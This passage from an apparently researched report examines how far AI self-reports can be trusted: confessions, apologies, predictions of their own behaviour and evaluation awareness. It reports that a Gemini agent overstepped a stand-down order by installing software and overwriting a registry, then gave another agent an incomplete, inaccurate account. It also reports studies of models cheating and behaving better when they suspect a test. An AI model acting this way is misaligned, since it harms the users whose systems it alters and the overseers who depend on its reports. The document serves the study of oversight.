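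### One failure, two accounts

The laboratory, at the University of Cincinnati, ran six agents. One, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled daily operations and had unrestricted access to the command line. It recommended installing a new developer tool immediately, but a reviewing agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 objected. The investigator decided to wait, and the reviewing agent told the Gemini agent to stand down.

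Six hours later the investigator forwarded a social-media thread about the tool, asked for the day's insights and then said "continué", meaning "go on". The Gemini agent replied that it would install the tool "with your approval" and began installing it in the same turn. Within minutes it had installed 107 add-ons, overwritten the registry that listed the laboratory's 17 existing ones, and installed a package system-wide. It then tried to run a command that needed administrator rights, but was blocked. The investigator told it to stop and pointed out that it had no approval. The agent conceded that it had misread "continué" as permission.

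The next day the agent wrote to the reviewing agent that "the process failed" because a piece of software was missing, and asked for a better way to manage such software. It left out the stand-down order and the investigator's objection. The message was also wrong. The command log shows that the add-ons and the package had installed successfully. The missing software had blocked only the tool's login set-up.

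In the debrief, by contrast, the agent acknowledged the stand-down order and said the forwarded thread had made the general instruction to be proactive seem more important. It called its conduct "a catastrophic error" and "a classic case of motivated reasoning".

Cuadros and Maiga recommend that investigators use structured questioning and not rely on unprompted reports, which may repeat whatever framing the agent had during the incident. The debrief was certainly the more accurate account of events, since the logs record the order and the agent's disregard of it. But this was a single incident in an unusually permissive set-up, and Cuadros, who built the system, also took part in it. The two accounts also had different audiences, which might have been enough to change the agent's story. The agent sent the message to another agent whose help it wanted with software, whereas the debrief was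 with the person who had stopped it.

Neither account, as published, mentions the overwritten registry or the 107 directories left on the disk. The reviewing agent also missed them, and nobody knew about them until a forensic review of the files found them three days after the incident. Anyone repairing the damage needed that information more than an admission of motivated reasoning.

### Did the debrief uncover the truth or supply the answer?

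The published debrief adds an explanation of the agent's actions but no facts about them that the logs did not already contain. It is hard to separate the agent's contribution to that explanation from the investigator's. The agent blamed a "critical weighting error". Cuadros and Maiga call the failure a "directive weighting error" and note that the agent's account is consistent with their interpretation. They print the agent's answers without the questions, so a reader can't tell whether the agent was repeating the investigator's phrase or introduced it himself, in which case the researchers may have taken the name of their diagnosis from the account that seems to support it. They treat the debrief as a narrative shaped by the questions and base their argument on the logs.

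Some details suggest that the agent was reconstructing its reasons. It introduced them with "My flawed logic was likely", and then dated the stand-down order to "yesterday", although it had just placed it correctly on the same day. It also said that it had concluded that the laboratory's systems were "brittle" just before the thread arrived. In the published log this conclusion first appears after the thread. (The systems had failed several times that day, so the agent's version is possible.)

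*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) explains why a later answer is weak evidence of an earlier state. Suppose a model plays a game in which the user must guess its number, and after several turns the user asks which number it chose. The model answers "7". The question added text to the model's input, so the answer comes from a changed internal state and doesn't show that the model had settled on 7 when the game began. A debrief question about conflicting orders changes an agent's state in the same way, and the agent may form its reasons only when asked for them. Later questions don't affect the log of its commands.

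In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked mostly small open models short factual questions and varied the user's reply to their answers. When the reply contained an answer, right or wrong, the models often adopted it. A bare "I think that's wrong" unsettled correct answers but corrected almost no wrong ones. In one test, 81 of a model's answers were still wrong after the question was repeated. Asking several more times corrected two, and starting a new chat corrected none, whereas stating the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording.

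If agents behave similarly, they will tend to repeat a diagnosis that an investigator puts into a question, and they will change their answer without improving it if the investigator only shows displeasure. In Tran's experiments, a retrieved sentence corrected 67% to 76% of persistent errors when it contained the answer, and at most 16% when it did not. The log is the obvious evidence to give an agent about its failure, though it will rarely be enough to establish why the agent acted as it did.

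A model can also accept a false account of its own actions. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had fifteen models choose the better of two texts and then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine models almost always corrected the false claim, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of trials. Some models accepted it much more often when their first reply had given only the choice, without reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, even though its real choice was still visible in the conversation. An agent may be similarly easy to mislead after its software replaces the session with a summary, because it no longer has most of its own earlier text.

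### The model that diagnosed itself best

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) describes a July 2026 experiment in which six models had to match three texts to their writers, state their confidence and name the cue they had used. Lee then told models the right answer and asked them to explain the one they had given. The texts were responses to an extra-credit question on a college biology final, "What is happiness? Are you happy?", by a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. The youngest had written the most formal and hedged response, and the oldest had written about ice-hockey tickets. Five of the models were recent, and Lee included GPT-4o, from 2024, for comparison.

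Lee varied the conditions over 1,081 sessions:

- no information about where the texts came from;
- a statement that they came from a community-college biology final;
- a neutral statement that they came from a written survey;
- a reminder that writers may adapt their style to their audience;
- no list of candidates, so that the model had to estimate each age itself;
- a request for a probability for each candidate in place of a single choice.

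The college label reduced the accuracy of the best model, Claude Fable 5, from 94% to 69%. The reminder about audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84% but made no detectable difference to the three weakest models. Without a list of candidates, those three never came within three years of the youngest writer's age.

After every session in the no-context, college-label and reminder conditions, Lee revealed the right answers and asked the model what had led it to its choices. This produced 603 explanations, which Lee coded by searching for word patterns chosen in advance. One pattern, for explanations that blamed the text or the set-up, matched only four. Another matched explanations containing a word that begins with "stereotyp".

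| Model | Correct matches, no context | Mean stated confidence, no context | Explanations that mention stereotyping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 60% of its 114 explanations and opened 108 of them by thanking the user, which no other model did. It was also the least accurate and most confident model, on a task where guessing would get a third of the matches right. Lee concludes that the model that named the bias most fluently was also the most influenced by it.

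The diagnosis was probably right. DeepSeek attributed the teenager's formal answer to one of the two older writers in 38 of 42 sessions without context, as a stereotype about formal writing would predict. But anyone who saw the right answers next to DeepSeek's could have made the same diagnosis. The experiment also doesn't show that self-criticism is a sign of bad judgement, since GPT-4o was almost as inaccurate and hardly ever mentioned stereotypes. Among the five models other than DeepSeek, the more accurate ones mentioned stereotypes more often. How readily a model criticises itself seems to depend on the particular model, and deployers can't treat it as evidence that the model is reliable or unreliable.

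Explanations could not carry over between the separate sessions, so Lee did not test whether the models could learn from them. Lee suggests testing this by presenting the texts again in a new order within the same session. The coding counts words without distinguishing self-criticism from other uses, and nobody checked it against independent human coders. The study also used only three texts on one topic, too few to show how often models misjudge writers in general.

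### Why models accept blame

"Why did you delete my files?" presupposes that the files are gone, that the model deleted them and that it should not have. A model that answers the question as asked accepts all three. Disputing any of them means contradicting an angry user, which training makes models less likely to do.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, taken from successive stages of training. Models that had only been pretrained rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, while every post-trained version did so to some extent. When the user's objection named an alternative, most of the post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones, so a concession is poor evidence that the model had doubts.

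A likely explanation is that human raters' preferences guide post-training, and people prefer some apologies to others. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 participants a chatbot's mistakes followed by pairs of apologies. Some apologies said only "I'm sorry", some focused on the harm to the user, and some explained the error. Participants preferred explanations overall and liked the bare apology least. However, they preferred the apology focused on harm after a sexist career suggestion, and showed no clear preference after an invented citation.

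The participants could not check whether an explanation was true. One of the researchers' explanations was that the chatbot generates responses from patterns in its training data without verifying them, which would fit nearly any error by any chatbot. About 12% of the reasons for rejecting an explanation were that it made excuses or shifted the blame. Raters with these preferences would reward a model for giving a cause, provided that the cause was its own fault. An account like the PocketOS confession, which dwelt on the agent's failings and left out the access token, would probably score well. But Ashktorab and colleagues did not train a model on these preferences, so this last step is an inference.

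It is unsafe to believe a model's confession on the grounds that it goes against the speaker's interest, although people often find confessions convincing for that reason. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), pairs of people and pairs of AI agents divided the credit for shared gains and the blame for shared losses. People who had taken the safer position claimed 47% of the credit on average but accepted only 30% of the blame. AI agents in that position took 43% of each on average, partly because they often chose the middle of the scale. Agents in the riskier position took somewhat less blame than credit, so the agents also showed some of the human bias, but it was weaker and distributed differently.

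*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports an opposing effect, in which a model tended to keep an answer when it could see that it had given that answer earlier. The tendency almost disappeared when the researchers attributed the earlier answer to a different model. A deployer who asks an agent to review "your session" may therefore get a different verdict from one who presents the same log as another agent's work.

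### How often models admit to errors they did not make

The best-known early measurement is in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). Sharma and colleagues asked assistants factual questions and then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions, so its admissions were almost no evidence that an answer was wrong.

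More recent measurements vary widely between models. In Wu's experiment, explicit pressure led thirteen models to abandon their stated preference in a median of 91.4% of trials. Some had reliably corrected calm misstatements of their choice, so they could evidently find the right answer in the conversation but still gave way under pressure.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, asked models about hidden habits that nobody had trained into them, such as inventing citations and dodging requests that might increase animal suffering. For each of four habits, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, falsely confessed on seven or eight of 40 questions. Two newer Qwen models, from Alibaba, confessed on none or one. Llama may sometimes invent citations, but it confessed to the animal-welfare habit just as often.

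The wording of the question also changed the answer. Llama said yes when the researchers asked whether it had a "hidden objective" and no when they asked about a "secret objective". A version of Llama that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective gave the same two answers, so this pair of questions could not distinguish it from the model without one. Cooney and colleagues conclude that simple self-reports from this model are too error-prone for real audits.

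These experiments tested factual answers, preferences and general habits. An agent questioned about its own work can consult a log, which should help it resist a false accusation, though Wu's results under pressure suggest the log may not be enough.

### Apologies and later conduct

A deployer might value an apology as a sign that a model will behave better in future, regardless of what it shows about the past. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano et al., 2026) tested this idea with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

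The researchers told two copies of the same model how the previous round had ended. Each copy decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision and message, and then chose its next move. Four models (Mistral Large 3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) played 8,640 such games in all. The researchers knew who was at fault because they had specified the previous round themselves.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected and rarely otherwise. Claude's apologies matched fault less closely and sometimes came after both players had cooperated. When Mistral had no information about earlier rounds, it apologised every time it had exploited a cooperating opponent and every time an opponent had exploited it, so its apology gave no evidence of which player had defected.

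The models differed just as much in whether they cooperated after apologising. After exploiting an opponent and apologising, GPT-5.5 cooperated in about 96% of games and Gemini in 99%. Claude cooperated in 73% of games when it apologised for exploiting an opponent and 41% when it did not. After mutual defection, Mistral cooperated less often when it apologised (49% of games) than when it did not (94%).

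In a further experiment, an agent that apologised could also take on part of its opponent's penalty. This should make the apology more credible, because the agent leaves itself worse off. After exploiting its opponent, Mistral took on part of the penalty in all 30 games but then cooperated in only 18. Claude took on part of it in 14 of 30 games and cooperated in five of those. GPT-5.5 and Gemini cooperated every time they took on part of the penalty, but they nearly always cooperated after apologising anyway.

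The models chose when to apologise, so these figures do not show that apologising changed their behaviour. A game with a stipulated past also differs greatly from a real failure such as a deleted database. Still, the same words preceded good conduct in one model and bad conduct in another, so a deployer would have to measure what an apology predicts for the model it uses.

### A control: accusing the model of something it did not do

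Models can also make the opposite error. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had denied making a change it had made, according to The Korea Times (2026). A deployer can measure both errors by asking the model the same accusing question about sessions in which it was at fault and sessions in which it was not.

Cooney and colleagues used a similar control. They trained some models to conceal a belief about the user's gender, then asked them about the user's age and hair colour as well as gender. The models were not hiding anything about age or hair colour, so a detector that reacted only to this form of question would wrongly flag those answers too.

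For an agent, the deployer needs a set of old sessions in which the cause of any failure is known. Among the sessions where the agent was not at fault, the most useful are those where something else caused a failure, such as a colleague deleting the table or a backup job failing. If all the data is intact, the agent can refute the accusation too easily. The deployer restores each session to its final state and asks the question in exactly the words used after the real incident, starting from a fresh copy each time so that one answer cannot influence the next. If the software summarised the real session before anyone questioned the agent, it should summarise the test sessions the same way.

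A model's replies can be hard to score. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study with 300 crowdworkers, found that people sometimes read a model's correction of a false statement as neutral or even as agreement. An apologetic reply that goes on to deny the charge could easily be mistaken for a confession. The deployer can avoid some of this confusion by asking the agent to finish with a plain yes or no and the log entry that supports it.

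Suppose the agent accepts blame in 19 of 20 sessions where it was at fault and in 12 of 20 where it was innocent. The likelihood ratio is about 1.6. If the deployer initially thought there was a 50% chance that the agent caused the real loss, a confession raises that to only 61%. The deployer can then repeat the test with a neutral request, such as "List every command that deleted data, and say who or what ran it." Suppose the agent now correctly identifies itself in 18 of the 20 sessions where it was at fault and wrongly identifies itself in one of the 20 where it was innocent. The ratio is 18, and an admission raises the probability from 50% to about 95%. The neutral request misses one more real fault, but an admission in response to it is much stronger evidence.

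Twenty sessions in which an agent did nothing wrong are enough to show whether it confesses to almost anything, but not to rule out false confessions. Even if it makes none in those 20 sessions, its true rate of false confession could be as high as about 15%.

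## Testing whether models can predict their own behaviour

Deployers also question models before anything has gone wrong. A deployer about to let an agent handle refunds might ask it whether it would break the refund policy for a customer who kept insisting. The agent's answer is a prediction, which the deployer can check by putting it in that situation many times and counting how often it breaks the policy.

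Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar ran this check on a large scale in *Strangers to Themselves*, published in September 2026. The models predicted their own behaviour poorly, and most of their accuracy came from general knowledge of how AI systems behave.

### How the study scored a forecast

In one of the study's nine evaluations, a model answers multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. When it gets one right, a simulated user insists that a different option is correct. For each subject, the researchers measure the share of right answers that the model then abandons. Separately, they describe the situation to the model and ask how many times out of 100 it would change its answer.

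Llama 3.3 70B forecast that it would give way 0% of the time in every subject, but it did give way, and more often in some subjects than in others. Its forecast would not have helped a deployer identify the subjects where it was most likely to do so.

Blandfort and Pawar's main measure is the correlation between the forecast rates and the measured ones. It is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in step, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if the forecasts tend to be high where the measured rates are low. Correlation does not depend on the overall level of the forecasts, so a model that forecast half the true rate everywhere would still score 1. A constant forecast such as Llama's has no defined correlation, and the researchers count it as 0. When they showed Llama the exact questions and the user's objection, its forecasts had a correlation of +0.20 with its measured rates. The average rate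 at which the other models gave way had a higher correlation with Llama's measured rates, +0.37, and could be calculated without asking Llama anything.

Even a perfect forecaster would not score 1, because the measured rates contain chance variation. A model that gives way 30% of the time in the long run could easily give way on 20% or 40% of the 20 questions in a subject. The researchers therefore simulated repeated measurements to estimate the highest correlation a perfect forecaster could reach, which they call the noise ceiling. They dropped any combination of model and evaluation whose ceiling was below about 0.71, because a low score there might mean only that the behaviour was too erratic to measure.

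The nine evaluations measured how often a model:

- abandoned a correct answer when the user objected;
- answered exam questions correctly;
- chose an answer it believed wrong because that answer earned more points;
- decided differently about applicants of different age, sex or race;
- used a forbidden tool as pressure on it mounted;
- broke an airline's policy for an insistent customer;
- handed that customer over to a human;
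- asserted something it did not believe because its instructions pushed it to;
- resorted to blackmail, leaked secrets or let someone die in staged scenarios that threatened its goals or its position.

The twelve entries came from six labs, and six of them were small or mid-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with and without written reasoning. The researchers compared fifteen ways of predicting the rates. They used part of the data to choose the best settings for each method, wrote down what they expected, and then scored each method once on the rest.

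### Whose behaviour the forecasts described

The table gives the average correlation for the most informative methods.

| Source of the prediction | Information supplied | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | A description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general | A description of the situation | +0.16 |
| The model, asked about itself | Its own measured rates in other situations | +0.19 |
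| An outside analyst (Claude Sonnet 4) | The same measured rates | +0.28 |
| The model, asked about itself | The exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general | The exact test questions | +0.28 |
| Other models, asked about themselves | The exact test questions | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | None, since nobody asks a model anything | +0.53 |

All the forecasts made by asking a model were weak. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in the measured rates, and one of 0.53 for about 28%. More information improved the forecasts, but it helped just as much when the question was about other AI agents. Models that saw the exact questions did no worse when asked about "capable AI agents in general" than when asked about themselves. The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 could be due to chance.

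The other models' answers probably had a real advantage over the model's own, whereas privileged access would give the model's own answers the advantage. In Blandfort and Pawar's identity-transfer test, a model's answers correlated at +0.27 with its own behaviour and at +0.25 with the behaviour of the other models.

The analyst may outperform the smaller models simply because Claude Sonnet 4 reads such records better than they do. To rule this out, the researchers had each of the six smaller models read its own record and those of the other five. The models did about equally well on both, with average correlations of +0.24 for their own record and +0.25 for the others'. A deployer with a record of an agent's past behaviour can therefore give it to whichever model reads records best, and gains nothing by choosing the agent itself.

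A little of the signal may still have been specific to the model. Forecasts from the exact questions kept a correlation of +0.12 with the measured rates after the researchers controlled for what the other models' behaviour predicted. Most of this came from the evaluations on demographic bias and on giving way to users. Another result suggests a possible source. When models forecast how well a named rival would do on exam questions, their forecasts correlated more strongly with their own accuracy (+0.28) than with the rival's (+0.21). A model that reads a question has probably begun to work out its own answer, and this affects its forecast for any model. The forecast would then contain some information about the model itself, but a deployer could get that more directly by having the model answer the question.

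About 4% of the measurable variation in a model's exam accuracy was specific to that model, since models do badly in the same subjects, but the share was about 97% for breaking the airline's policy. The researchers estimated this share by dividing the correlation between a model's rates and the other models' average by the noise ceiling, squaring the result and subtracting it from 1. A correlation of 0.6 and a ceiling of 0.9, for example, would give a share of about 56%.

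Every method did badly in the airline case, which is the closest to a deployer's usual problem. The models' forecasts of their own behaviour had a correlation of +0.01 with what they did when the forecasts were based on a description, and +0.11 when they were based on the opening of each task. For the other models' measured behaviour, the correlation was −0.09. Measuring other models is a good substitute for testing an agent only where models behave alike, so a deployer who wants to know when a particular agent will break its rules has to run that agent.

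Running a model on invented examples may not be enough to predict its behaviour. The researchers had another model write scenarios from the same descriptions, then measured how each model behaved in them. This was the most expensive method, yet its results had an average correlation of only +0.14 with behaviour in the real evaluations. It worked well for the scenarios involving blackmail, leaks and deaths (+0.56). For those scenarios, it did worse when the scenario writer saw the original prompts, because the new scenarios copied the format of an email inbox but seldom recreated the pressure that led models to misbehave. Deployers can avoid this problem by running the model on their own past tasks, restored to their starting state.

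### Why "I would not" is weak reassurance

Across all nine evaluations, the models' forecasts from a description averaged 19 percentage points below the measured rates. The largest error was for forbidden tools. Every model denied in every situation that it would use one, but the measured rates of use averaged about 42%. In the terms of the first section, this denial has a likelihood ratio of 1, because models give it whether they misuse the tools often or rarely.

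Some of this error comes from a general tendency to underestimate bad behaviour by AI systems, and some appears only when a model is asked about itself. The next table separates the two for the six harmful behaviours. The figures are average errors in percentage points, and a minus sign means the forecast was too low.

| Behaviour | Forecast about itself | Forecast about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
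| Abandoning a correct answer | −8 | +5 |
| Choosing a wrong answer for points | −2 | +31 |
| Breaking the airline's policy | −12 | −5 |
| Using a forbidden tool | −42 | −35 |
| Asserting something it does not believe | −34 | −19 |
| Blackmail, leaks or letting someone die | −33 | −17 |

On average, making the model the subject of the question lowered the forecast by 15 points. For exam accuracy, where a high figure reflects well on the model, it raised the forecast by 7. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is less secure than those they had specified in advance, but the shift made the model look better for all six behaviours.

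Models' forecasts are much less flattering when the questions are about AI agents in general, but they are still unreliable. Models greatly overestimated how often other systems would choose a wrong answer to earn points. Across all nine evaluations, the typical error, ignoring direction, was 27 points for questions about AI agents in general and 25 for questions about the model itself.

Blandfort and Pawar found a likely reason for the difference in individual answers. A model tends to state a policy ("I would not") and answer exactly zero when asked what it would do, but it estimates a frequency when asked about a typical assistant. In the second case, it may reason that systems trained on human approval give a lot of weight to a confident user. When the researchers paired the answers question by question, 27% of pairs had a zero for the model itself and a higher figure for AI agents in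 general, while only 3% had the reverse.

A more precise question can strengthen the denial. The researchers first asked in vague terms about choosing answers for points, then spelled out that this meant picking a wrong answer. The average forecast of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell from 75% to 0%, and that of DeepSeek V4 Flash from 44% to 8%. Anonymity did not help, and neither did a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects, in which the respondent says only how many items on a list apply. Informal wording with a remark that models do this all the time produced useful answers about forbidden tools from only one model.

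Forced choices worked somewhat better. When the researchers described two situations and asked the model in which one it was more likely to misbehave, the average correlation was +0.22, the best result from a description alone. In this format, the model doesn't have to state a figure that makes it look bad. A deployer with no other evidence could use it to decide which situations to test first.

These forecasts err in the opposite direction from the confessions in the previous section. Models deny beforehand that they would misbehave, but after a failure many accept blame when asked an accusing question, even for things they did not do. The two patterns could both arise if models produce what a good assistant would be expected to say, which is a promise beforehand and an apology afterwards. No experiment here has tested that explanation directly. If it is right, a deployer can't correct a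 model's statements about itself by always adjusting them in the same direction. An apology that ends with "I will check first next time" may contain both errors, because it combines a confession with a forecast.

### What scale and training changed

Larger models were not clearly better at predicting their own behaviour. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, the correlation for forecasts made from a description was only 0.02 higher for frontier models than for smaller ones (95% interval −0.12 to +0.17). With the exact questions, the average correlation was +0.36 for frontier models and +0.32 for smaller ones. Written reasoning improved these forecasts for two of the three frontier models, but it also improved their forecasts about AI agents in general.

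The interval is too wide to rule out a modest gain from scale. Among the twelve entries, those that scored higher on the exam questions also tended to forecast better from a description. This trend was not statistically significant, but testing more models might confirm it. The strongest systems released since then, such as Claude Fable 5.2, were not tested.

Earlier work had suggested that training could give a model self-knowledge. Binder et al. (*Looking Inward*, 2025) trained one model to predict simple properties of its own answers, and trained a second model on the same facts to predict those properties of the first model's answers. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, which they took as evidence that it had privileged access to information about itself. The method succeeded with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 on simple tasks, but failed on more complex tasks and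 on tasks unlike those in training.

Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training and found that it taught a narrower skill than a deployer needs. Llama 3.3's accuracy at predicting properties of its next answer, such as the second word, rose from 46% to 74% on new kinds of prompt. Its forecasts of how it tends to behave across many situations hardly improved, and their average correlation with its actual behaviour went from +0.18 to +0.19. Three other models showed the same pattern.

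The researchers hypothesize that the computation that produces an answer already contains information about that answer, so training only has to make that information available for the model to report. But no single computation contains information about how often a model gives way to users over hundreds of conversations, and training can only teach the model a figure to repeat.

They also trained each of four models on measurements of its own bias towards "yes", meaning how much more often it endorses a behaviour when doing so requires a "yes" than when it requires a "no". Training helped every model predict this bias for new kinds of question. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the correlation between predicted and measured bias rose from −0.17 to +0.72.

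The same weights produce a model's forecast and its behaviour, so training that changes one can change the other. Such training moved the bias itself by 27 percentage points in Llama and by 5 in Google's Gemma. A model trained on a record of its own behaviour may therefore describe how it behaved before training. The developer can check this only by measuring the behaviour again, which produces the figures that the self-report was meant to supply.

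Such training can also improve a model's forecasts without improving its self-knowledge. On the evaluation of demographic bias, the correlation between Llama's forecasts and its actual behaviour rose by 0.22. The correlation for predictions based on other models' behaviour, which ignore what Llama says about itself, rose by 0.13, because training had made Llama's behaviour more typical and so easier for anyone to predict. That leaves a gain of about 0.09 that might be self-knowledge.

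A model could look up its measured record when someone asks about its reliability, without any change to its weights. Its statements could then be accurate because they would rest on a record that the deployer can also read.

### Other comparisons of stated and actual behaviour

Two other studies from 2026 also found little agreement between what models say about themselves and what they do. Many earlier tests had used personality questionnaires written for people, so their poor results may only show that human traits are the wrong ones to ask a model about. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 statements about habits of language models, such as refusing too often or adding unwanted disclaimers. He put each statement to the models 30 times and compared the answers with how 151 people rated 2,500 samples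 of the models' behaviour. The average correlation was 0.09.

Wordiness was a partial exception at 0.40, 71% of the maximum possible given the reliability of the ratings. A model's statement that it tends to write long answers is therefore some evidence that it does, though the deployer could find this out by reading a few answers.

Contreras also had language models rate the same behaviour. On responsiveness, the self-descriptions matched these models' ratings (0.53) much more closely than people's (0.18), and differences in length and formatting did not explain the gap. A deployer who uses one model to check another's self-description could therefore be reassured by the result even if human readers would disagree with the description.

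*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) tested whether, within individual models, stronger agreement with a statement of preference was associated with acting on it more in scenarios built from that statement. The relationship was inconsistent, and for several traits it was negative, meaning that stronger agreement generally went with less of the behaviour.

Blandfort and Pawar also cite five studies in which stated preferences or values did predict behaviour in particular settings. These studies include *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), by Slama and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, and *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues. Another, by Chiu and colleagues, is about which values a model puts first in risky dilemmas.

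Blandfort and Pawar object that these studies lacked a generic baseline. If most assistants describe themselves as valuing honesty and most are fairly honest, their self-descriptions will match their behaviour even if no model has information specific to itself. This objection matters a good deal to a deployer choosing between two models based on their self-described values, but less to one who only wants a correct forecast.

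Their results do not rule out success in particular settings. In one method, they named two conflicting values and asked the model how often it would favour the first. The average correlation was only +0.09, but it was +0.26 for asserting things the model did not believe. Stated values may therefore be informative for some behaviours, but a deployer would have to test which ones.

### How far to trust the measured behaviour

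In four of the nine evaluations, the model acted as an agent over many steps, but even the most informative version of the question showed it only the opening state. A poor forecast in those four may reflect how hard it is to predict a long exchange with an insistent customer, which an outside expert couldn't do either. The two airline measures had only seven test situations each, so any one model's correlation on them is imprecise. The results are most reliable for the five evaluations in which the model saw everything relevant.

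Low variation also limited the tests. Models behave almost identically on exam subjects, so a failure to show individual self-knowledge there means little, because each model has little distinctive behaviour to know about. The frontier models Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never misbehaved in the scenarios involving blackmail, leaks and deaths, which left no differences between situations to predict. Of the thirteen results that Blandfort and Pawar had specified in advance, nine held up and a tenth did in part. They had expected to rule out any appreciable benefit from scale, for example, but could not.

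A model may also get a perfect score in a staged scenario because it recognised the staging. The measured rate would then describe how the model behaves under test, and a self-report that disagreed with it might still be right about ordinary use. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their controls cannot detect this. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, though the company had seen only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

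In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that in 43% of Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, an examination of the model's internals linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how large the effect on behaviour was, or in which direction it went.

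A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour substantially. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Another LessWrong post, peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), describes giving Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate from 57% to 53%. The post calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single, rather artificial environment.

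If models generally behave better when they suspect a test, the understatement that Blandfort and Pawar measured would be smaller than the real one. Suppose a model forecasts that it will cheat in 5% of runs, then cheats in 7% under test and 34% in use. The forecast would look excellent in the evaluation but be badly wrong in use. The objection would favour self-reports only if models behaved worse under test than in use, which could happen if a model treated a staged scenario as fiction.

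A deployer has an advantage over the researchers because it can observe the agent's ordinary work. It can calculate failure rates from logs of real tasks, which avoids the artificial prompts that reveal to the agent that it is being tested. These rates still omit misconduct that leaves no trace in the logs, and if a failure is rare, the deployer may have to wait a long time for enough cases to estimate its rate.

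## Testing whether stated confidence matches success

A failure rate from the logs is an average over an agent's tasks, but a deployer deciding whether to hand over one task or check one result needs an estimate for that task. The model's own confidence is the obvious candidate, and it is fairly easy to test because most tasks eventually succeed or fail.

### Three ways to obtain a confidence

The oldest method uses *token probabilities*. Before a model produces each token, it computes a probability for every token it could produce. If it gives "B" a probability of 0.8 in a multiple-choice question, its confidence in B is 0.8. This requires no extra computation, but providers often withhold the probabilities. They are also less informative for long answers, because a model that gets a fact right every time may still give each particular wording a low probability. The probabilities can also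 cluster near 1. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o Mini had a confidence of 1.0 on 45.7% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, so this measure could not rank those answers against each other.

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any model, including those whose providers give access only to the text output. But the percentage is also generated text, and training shapes it like any other text.

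A third method is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If seven answers out of ten give the same year, the confidence is 0.7. Free-text answers first need to be grouped by meaning. A mistake that the model makes every time gets a confidence of 1.0. Ten runs also cost ten times as much as one, and an agent that changes files needs a fresh copy of its environment for each run.

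*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the three methods on agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. At the end of a run, the stated percentage separated right answers from wrong ones better than any measure based on token probabilities, for all five models on all three question sets. It also beat agreement among eight runs in four of six comparisons. Most of the recent evidence is therefore about stated percentages, which are also the easiest for a deployer to get.

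### Scoring the forecasts

Researchers commonly use two scores, and lower is better for both. To calculate the *expected calibration error*, they group the tasks by confidence, take the gap between each group's average confidence and its success rate, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The *Brier score* is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence from 0 to 1, and y is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed.

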